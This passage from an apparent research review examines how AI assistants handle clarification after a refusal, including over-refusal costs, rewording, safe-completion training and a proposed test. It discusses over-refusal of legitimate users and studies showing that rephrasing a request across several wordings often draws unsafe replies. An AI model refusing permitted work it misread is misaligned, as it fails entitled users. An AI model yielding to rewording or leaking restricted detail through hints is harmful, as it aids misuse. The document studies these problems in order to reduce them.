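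That is the opposite of what should happen after a benign clarification. It is still defensible, because the explanation changes the risk and a wrong answer could lead to a death. But someone who mentions a miserable week and then asks a routine question about their tablets may learn to hide their distress, which is the information the assistant most needs.

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to reduce the harm by keeping the conversation going. OpenAI says the assistant should never change the subject or quit when a user raises a mental health problem. Anthropic asks Claude to leave people a way to get help, including those who have had a bad experience with crisis services. Users still don't get the information they asked for, but these instructions address the feeling of abandonment.

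### When the user can't find the trouble source

Second-language speakers rely on repair for a different reason. They are more likely to use a word that doesn't mean what they intend, and less likely to know which word caused the problem. Suppose a French speaker wants to cook *poisson* (fish) for guests and asks in English how to prepare "poison" for them. A current model would probably spot the slip, but one that missed it might reply only that it can't help.

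The user thinks "poison" means fish, so they make the sentence more polite but leave the word in. To the assistant, this looks like the same dangerous request in new words, and a rule that discounts rewordings would make it repeat its mistake each time the user rephrased. If the assistant had said that it couldn't help with harming anyone, the user could have worked out what had gone wrong. Better still, it could have suggested that the user might have meant fish.

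Anthropic's published rules don't forbid that guess, because their ban on safer assumptions covers only content directed at a child. The example shows why extending the ban to everything would be a mistake. However, it is based on how repair works, not on data about how often second-language speakers meet this problem.

The harm done by refusing to reconsider depends heavily on how often the first refusal is wrong. Suppose an assistant declines 1,000 requests, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly, and half of the users in each group reword their requests. If it judges each rewording afresh, and answers 10 per cent of those it should decline and 60 per cent of those it should answer, it will make 45 wrongful disclosures and help 30 people whom it had misunderstood. A rule against reconsidering would prevent those disclosures but leave the 30 people without help.

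Now suppose that half of the first refusals were wrong. If the assistant decides afresh, it makes 25 wrongful disclosures and helps 150 people. The same rule now prevents fewer disclosures and fails five times as many users. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the rule works well for requests that an assistant can judge accurately the first time, such as one for the chorus of a famous song, but badly for ambiguous ones.

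The number of mistaken refusals worth accepting also depends on how much harm a disclosure would do. Anthropic can reasonably accept more of them to keep Claude from helping someone abuse a child than to keep it from reproducing a few lines of a song. These refusals still burden people trying to protect children, such as a parent who finds an unfamiliar coded term on a child's phone and can't learn its meaning from Claude. Anthropic lets Claude describe warning signs in general terms, with a few examples, but judges that a long annotated list of phrases would add little for parents and could serve an abuser as a script.

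### Who can get an exception

Some users can avoid these burdens by proving who they are. Anthropic offers approved organisations Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but lacks its extra safety measures for information with both good and bad uses. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic invites teams whose legitimate work is affected to apply for adjusted safeguards through its verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences research.

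Verification is hard to fake, so it is a good way to reduce mistaken refusals, but it mostly helps organisations with a recognised job to do. A student working alone would find it harder to qualify, and verification can't show that a user meant "fish". Under the app's instructions, Claude can tell an unhappy user about the thumbs-down button, which sends feedback to Anthropic but doesn't settle the matter in the conversation.

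### Explaining a refusal without teaching a way round it

Developers disagree less about openness than their rules suggest. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that people need a clear public framework for how AI systems should behave. Anthropic publishes much of its prompt, including the rule that Claude shouldn't reveal the exact limits on child safety. Both companies also withhold some details. OpenAI explains that a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information can itself contain that information.

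Explaining a refusal helps sincere users repair a misunderstanding, but it can also show ill-intentioned users what to change. CarryOnBench included users who pushed back against refusals, but it didn't test what they learned from the reasons models gave. This argument for secrecy is plausible, but none of the studies described here measured how much an explanation helps people get round a rule.

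A more detailed explanation of a refusal gives more away. If the assistant said "I can't help with hurting a child", the programmer with the "child" process would see that it had misread the question, and an ill-intentioned user would learn nothing new. "I refused because you used this word" would help the French speaker most, but it would also show an ill-intentioned user which word to avoid. Anthropic's instruction to state the principle therefore preserves most of the benefit for users who can find the trouble source themselves, but much less for those who can't.

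Another drawback of stating a principle is that it often amounts to an ethical reason, which places responsibility on the user. A policy reason can be just as vague about where the line is without implying that the user did anything wrong. For example, "I don't reproduce song lyrics" reveals no more than a lecture about theft. When the assistant is unsure what the user meant, the policy reason is kinder and more accurate.

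If local law requires OpenAI's models to leave out something the company's own rules would allow, OpenAI says each reply must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. This standard is useful because it lets users tell an incomplete answer from a complete one and decide whether to look elsewhere. It is compatible with Anthropic's rule for drawings, under which Claude names the character it won't draw but doesn't list the missing features.

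Assistants can also explain some of their limits before anyone makes a request. Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants tell people early on what support they can and can't provide. This lets a person in distress choose another source of help before telling the assistant everything. It gives little help to someone who wants to disguise a request, because a general notice doesn't show which words in a particular message led to a refusal.

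## What would safe clarification look like?

A clarification is safe if it helps the user understand more without revealing any more of what the assistant is withholding. The table sets out one procedure for this. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, but no published study appears to have tested the whole procedure.

| Step | What the assistant does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify what the follow-up does | Looks for confusion, new information and repetition, and deals with each part of a mixed message | Proposal |
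| 2. If the user is confused | Rewords the answer without adding restricted detail | Proposal |
| 3. If the user gives new information | Decides again, weighing how easily someone could fake it and how severe the harm would be | Partly tested: explanations make replies more useful, but the weighing is a proposal |
| 4. If the user only repeats the request | Checks for a misreading, then keeps its decision | Partly tested: models are often inconsistent when the wording changes |
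| 5. If the purpose matters | Asks an open question before naming any acceptable purpose | Proposal |
| 6. If the user offers a guess | Gives right and wrong guesses the same reply | Proved for databases, but a proposal for assistants |
| 7. If it withholds something | Explains why and offers concrete help towards the legitimate goal | Tested in single replies |
| 8. Before it replies | Checks what the whole conversation would disclose, including the draft | Tested on small models with maths problems |

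### Working out what has changed

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to add a safety check without retraining a model. In one, the model first infers the user's intent, then answers or refuses. In the other, it drafts a reply, and a separate step checks the draft for harm before the user sees it.

An assistant could adapt the first method to follow-ups by checking whether they contain new facts. If they don't, the user is either confused or asking again. This should be easier than judging intentions, because the assistant can compare the new message with the earlier ones.

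If the user is confused, the assistant can use shorter sentences, define words and add ordinary background. The requirement to keep "the same level of detail" applies only to restricted content, so an explanation can be longer than the original and still be safe.

In their experiment with harmless users, Zheng and colleagues treated it as a fault when a model repeated information it had already given. That makes sense when the user has explained a legitimate purpose and should get more information. But after a user signals confusion, the assistant should repeat itself on the restricted topic.

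### When new information should change the answer

If the rules leave the decision to the assistant's judgement, it should answer when

odds of misuse × (harm of a wrongful answer ÷ harm of a wrongful refusal) < 1.

In the earlier example, the user's respectable but unverified explanation lowered the odds of misuse from 1:99 to about 1:119. That changes the decision only if a wrongful answer is between 99 and about 119 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If it is 50 times as bad, the assistant should answer with or without the explanation, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the assistant should decline either way.

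The identity check in that example lowered the odds to about 1:20,000, so it would change the decision for any harm ratio between 99 and about 20,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why an assistant should rarely release very dangerous information based on a claim it can't check, and why users often shouldn't have to explain themselves when the risk is mild.

Developers can train models to identify which facts matter. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model write pairs of dilemmas that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether someone had given authorisation, so that each dilemma in a pair called for a different response. They then trained the model on these dilemmas, using its own judgements of its answers.

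On a test of harmful requests involving software tools, the model's harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100, while its score on harmless versions of the tasks hardly changed. It also ended with the right answer slightly more often after a user challenged it (86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 84.2). These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed. The training used single messages, so the model never practised revising a decision in the middle of a conversation.

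### When only the wording has changed

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how much wording affects safety. They used GPT-5.4 to write 115 sets of requests, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. Twenty models answered these requests separately, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies.

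On average, all five ambiguous wordings got safe replies in 53 per cent of sets and unsafe replies in 21 per cent. In the other 25 per cent, the replies were mixed. Someone who tried all five wordings would therefore get at least one unsafe reply in about 47 per cent of sets. If they tried only one, chosen at random, the chance of an unsafe reply would be between 26 and 42 per cent.

An assistant that kept its decision when only the wording changed would remove that advantage. The models in this test never saw their earlier replies, so the advantage may already be smaller within a conversation, where a model can see them. In the cybersecurity experiment by Yang and colleagues, a history of refusals made models less willing to answer.

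The drawback is that the assistant may have misunderstood the first request. Before repeating a refusal, it should look for a plausible harmless reading and offer it to the user, as with the cook who wrote "poison" for "fish". Offering a reading is safe if the resulting answer would not help someone who lied about having meant it. If no such reading exists, the assistant should repeat the refusal and give the same reason.

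### Training models to help within limits

An assistant that withholds something still has to choose what to offer. With GPT-5, OpenAI changed how it trains models to make this choice. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. For example, o3, an older OpenAI model, fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks but refused when the researchers asked for the same information in more suspicious terms.

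Safe-completion training has two main stages. In the first, a model is given the relevant safety policy and writes example answers, and developers filter out the unsafe ones. The model being trained then learns to produce the same reasoning and answers without seeing the policy. Each answer takes one of three forms: a direct answer, a safe completion, or a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives.

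The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model scores how safe a reply is (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

A reply can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's underlying goal in another way. Suppose a dangerous but complete answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A safe reply with useful alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6. The reward therefore favours offering safe alternatives over only refusing.

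Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 sensitive prompts from real ChatGPT conversations to compare two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with safe completion was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the others, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other version only refused.

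Human reviewers largely agreed with these results on a sample of 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30 per cent.

GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, reviewers' software rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain all of the gap.

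The rewards in safe-completion training apply to one reply at a time. Unless the safety scorer takes earlier replies into account, a model could receive the full reward for each of a series of small hints that together give away the answer. The training therefore supports offering alternative help, but doesn't establish that the help stays safe through repeated clarification.

### A general answer can still be unsafe

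OpenAI's method allows high-level information when a detailed answer would be too risky. Uppaal and colleagues found this less reliable than it sounds. They sorted replies to ambiguous requests into four response modes.

| What the model did | Share of replies | How often the reply was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | About 2% | Too few to report |
| Gave a high-level answer to the original request | 22% | 58% |
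| Turned the request into a safer task and helped with that | 54% | 19% |
| Answered the original request directly | 22% | 52% |

Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked email account without saying whose it is. A high-level answer would describe the general ways people get past a login. A model that chose a safer task would explain how to use the provider's official recovery process. The recovery instructions can be more detailed than the high-level answer, because their details help the account's owner and are of little use to anyone else.

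Uppaal and colleagues suggest that general answers can reveal how something works or where it is weak, even without giving steps. Models were also less likely to give safe replies across all three versions of a task when the user wanted an explanation or troubleshooting than when they wanted a plan. This is a concern for repair because clarifying an answer usually means explaining it.

The models chose their own response modes, so some of the difference may come from the requests rather than the modes. For example, a model might give high-level answers mainly to requests that are especially hard to handle safely. The grader also scored harm on ambiguous requests an average of 0.71 points lower than human annotators did, on a scale from 0 to 3, so the true unsafe rates could be higher. However, this check used replies from only one model.

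Safe clarification also conflicts with what users like. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 replies and preferred general information without actionable specifics, whatever the user's motive. Uppaal and colleagues graded much the same kind of reply unsafe more than half the time. An assistant should probably be specific about a safer task, even if some users would rather have a general answer to their original question.

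Good explanations can make refusals more accurate as well as more pleasant. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small open models on different kinds of refusal. Some examples began with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Others omitted the phrase and explained the specific danger, for instance that counterfeiting money is illegal.

A Llama model trained on refusals that combined stock phrases with specific reasons answered only 39 and 41 per cent of requests on two tests of harmless requests that look alarming. When trained on specific reasons alone, it answered 80 and 72 per cent. It also complied with slightly more harmful requests, at 4 and 5 per cent compared with 2 per cent on both tests. Kim and Kim argue that stock refusals teach a model to react to alarming words. They didn't test whether the reasons helped users understand a refusal.

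Developers can improve the tone of a refusal without changing the decision. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that prompts based on psychological practice raised ratings of refusal quality by 28 per cent while preserving refusal behaviour. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and safer alternatives.

### Checking the draft

An assistant may recognise that it should withhold something and still include it. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model ambiguous requests that it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often identified the need for a limited answer or a refusal, although its original reply had gone too far. Other models more often identified no need for limits.

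A model like GPT-5.4 needs to check its draft against everything it has already said, because better classification of the user's message won't be enough. Developers can train separate models to help with this. *UniGuard* (2026) includes instructions for generating practice conversations in which the safe or unsafe label depends on several turns.

The check should cover refusals too, since they can also confirm a guess. A developer can test for this by changing the secret, keeping the conversation the same, and checking that the assistant's replies don't change.

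### Should the assistant ask before answering?

The best reason for an assistant to ask first is that it can't take back a disclosure. If it guesses wrong about a restricted request, the user's correction comes after the harm. Su and Cardie argue that developers should reward models for expressing uncertainty and asking questions, as well as for answering accurately.

An open question about purpose, such as "What are you trying to do?", can also reveal a safer way to help. The person with the locked account might want to recover old photographs, for example. Explaining a purpose worked well for the simulated users in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but they volunteered their explanations, so it is unclear whether asking for one would work as well.

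Asking for clarification also has drawbacks. It delays people with ordinary requests, and anyone can lie about their purpose. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, clarify-first prompts slightly lowered d′, although users never got to answer the questions.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, propose listing a request's possible meanings and answering each one in a single reply. They trained models to do this on conversational questions and on requests that a computer must translate into formal queries. Their models covered more of the valid answers than the comparison methods did, and users didn't need another turn to get them.

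Listing the possible readings of a request and answering each one works well when every reading is harmless. If one is harmful, the assistant would have to leave that answer out, and the list would show an ill-intentioned user which reading to claim. For the programmer's question about a "child", the assistant could just answer the computing question.

An assistant should answer straight away when it can usefully answer a harmless reading of the request. It should ask first when the possible readings need different answers and a wrong guess would disclose something restricted. Asking what users mean is usually better than asking why they want to know, because users who lie about what they meant get an answer to a question they didn't have. In an emergency, the assistant should give urgent advice before asking anything.

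### A dental infection

Suppose a user in England has toothache, and swelling has spread from their gum to their cheek over several days. They plan to treat it at home and ask what medicine to take. The assistant says that it can't recommend a medicine for this and that they need urgent care. The user replies that they don't understand why it won't recommend one.

The user is confused about the refusal and may also be repeating the request. They haven't given any new information. A good reply would explain the danger and keep the decision:

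"Call 999 or go to A&E now if you're finding it hard to breathe, speak, swallow or open your mouth. Do the same if your eye is swollen or painful, your sight has changed, there's a lot of swelling in your mouth, or the swelling is growing quickly. Don't drive yourself."

"If none of those applies, call your dentist or 111 now and tell them that the swelling has spread to your cheek. The infection is in your tooth or gum and won't go away on its own, so a dentist needs to treat the cause and drain the pus. If the infection keeps spreading, it can become life-threatening. Someone needs to examine you to see how far it has spread, which I can't do. You can ask them about the pain as well."

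Most of the emergency signs come from the NHS's *Dental abscess*, a public advice page from Britain's health service. NHS inform's *Dental abscess*, the Scottish equivalent, explains that treatment removes the source of the infection and drains the pus. Patient.info's *Dental abscess* warns that infection in the floor of the mouth can spread to the face, neck or brain.

The warning about fast-growing swelling follows SDCEP's *Dental abscess*, guidance for Scottish dentists that lists rapidly spreading infection among the reasons to transfer a patient. The guidance uses the clinical word "trismus", which the assistant replaces with "hard to open your mouth". The simpler wording makes the danger clearer without suggesting any home treatment.

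The reply contains several facts that the first refusal didn't, but none of them helps the user choose a medicine. A poor reply would apologise, explain the danger by describing what a dentist would usually prescribe, and advise the user to see a dentist. The user would then have much of what they had asked for, and could ignore the advice.

If the user then says they don't have a dentist, the assistant should take that into account, for example by explaining that 111 can tell them where to get help and that a GP surgery can't provide dental treatment. Not having a dentist changes how the user should get care, but it doesn't make home treatment safer.

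If the user names a medicine and asks whether it would work, the assistant should give the same reply whatever they name. If they say they have already taken something and feel worse, that is new information about an emergency, and the assistant should tell them to get medical help immediately and to say what they took.

This strictness could leave a user in severe pain without advice on relieving it. NHS inform publishes general advice on pain relief for people waiting to see a dentist, and warns them not to use pain relief to put off treatment. A developer could reasonably let the assistant share that advice once the user has arranged care. Under the stricter rule, the assistant can at least make sure the user asks someone qualified about the pain.

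### How to test the procedure

Researchers could test the procedure with pairs of users who make similar requests, only one of whom is entitled to the answer. A harmless version could use the marble puzzle, with one user a teacher preparing a lesson and the other a student doing homework. Each user's first message should contain imperfect clues to their role, so that the assistant has room to improve.

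Every conversation would begin with the same request for each type of user and the same cautious first reply. The researchers would then randomly assign one of four follow-ups: a sign of confusion, new information, a rewording or an unrelated question. After the assistant replied, every user would repeat the original request word for word. The conversations with an unrelated question would show how much an extra turn and a second attempt change the assistant's answer by themselves.

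New information needs two versions. In one, both users claim the same respectable purpose, so the claim can't help the assistant tell them apart. In the other, the system provides a verified record of who is a teacher. If the assistant follows the procedure well, the results should compare with those for the unrelated question as follows.

| Follow-up | Discriminability (d′) | Threshold for withholding (c) | Disclosure to students | User understanding |
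|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of confusion | Same | Same | Same | Better |
| Rewording | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Same unverified purpose from both users | Same | Almost the same | Almost the same | Same or better |
| Verified record | Higher | May change as the two groups become easier to separate | Same or lower | Better for teachers |

The researchers should count a hit when the assistant withholds the answer from a student, and a false alarm when it withholds it from a teacher. That way, a safe completion counts as withholding even if it doesn't look like a refusal. If the assistant asks a question, the user should answer it before the researchers score the result.

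An assistant might withhold the answer from every student in a small sample, which would make d′ infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid this problem with a small correction:

corrected rate = (number withheld + 0.5) ÷ (number of cases + 1).

If the assistant withheld the answer in all 40 cases, the corrected rate would be 40.5 ÷ 41, or about 98.8 per cent.

The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose each follow-up had 400 teachers and 400 students, and the assistant withheld the answer from 5 per cent of teachers and 80 per cent of students. The margin of error would be about ±0.25 for d′ and about ±0.35 for the difference in d′ between two follow-ups, so the test could miss smaller differences. Using the same puzzles for every follow-up would help.

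To measure total disclosure, researchers could give the full transcripts to some people who can't solve the puzzle unaided and only the first reply to others, then compare how often each group finds the answer. To measure understanding, they should ask real users to explain the reply in their own words, say why the assistant left something out and describe what they could do next.

Finally, the researchers should run the test with three sets of instructions: the assistant's usual ones, the full procedure, and a prompt of similar length that only urges caution. If the procedure works no better than the cautious prompt, it has only made the assistant stricter, as system prompts often do. The procedure should also improve users' understanding and let more teachers get the answer without disclosing more to students.
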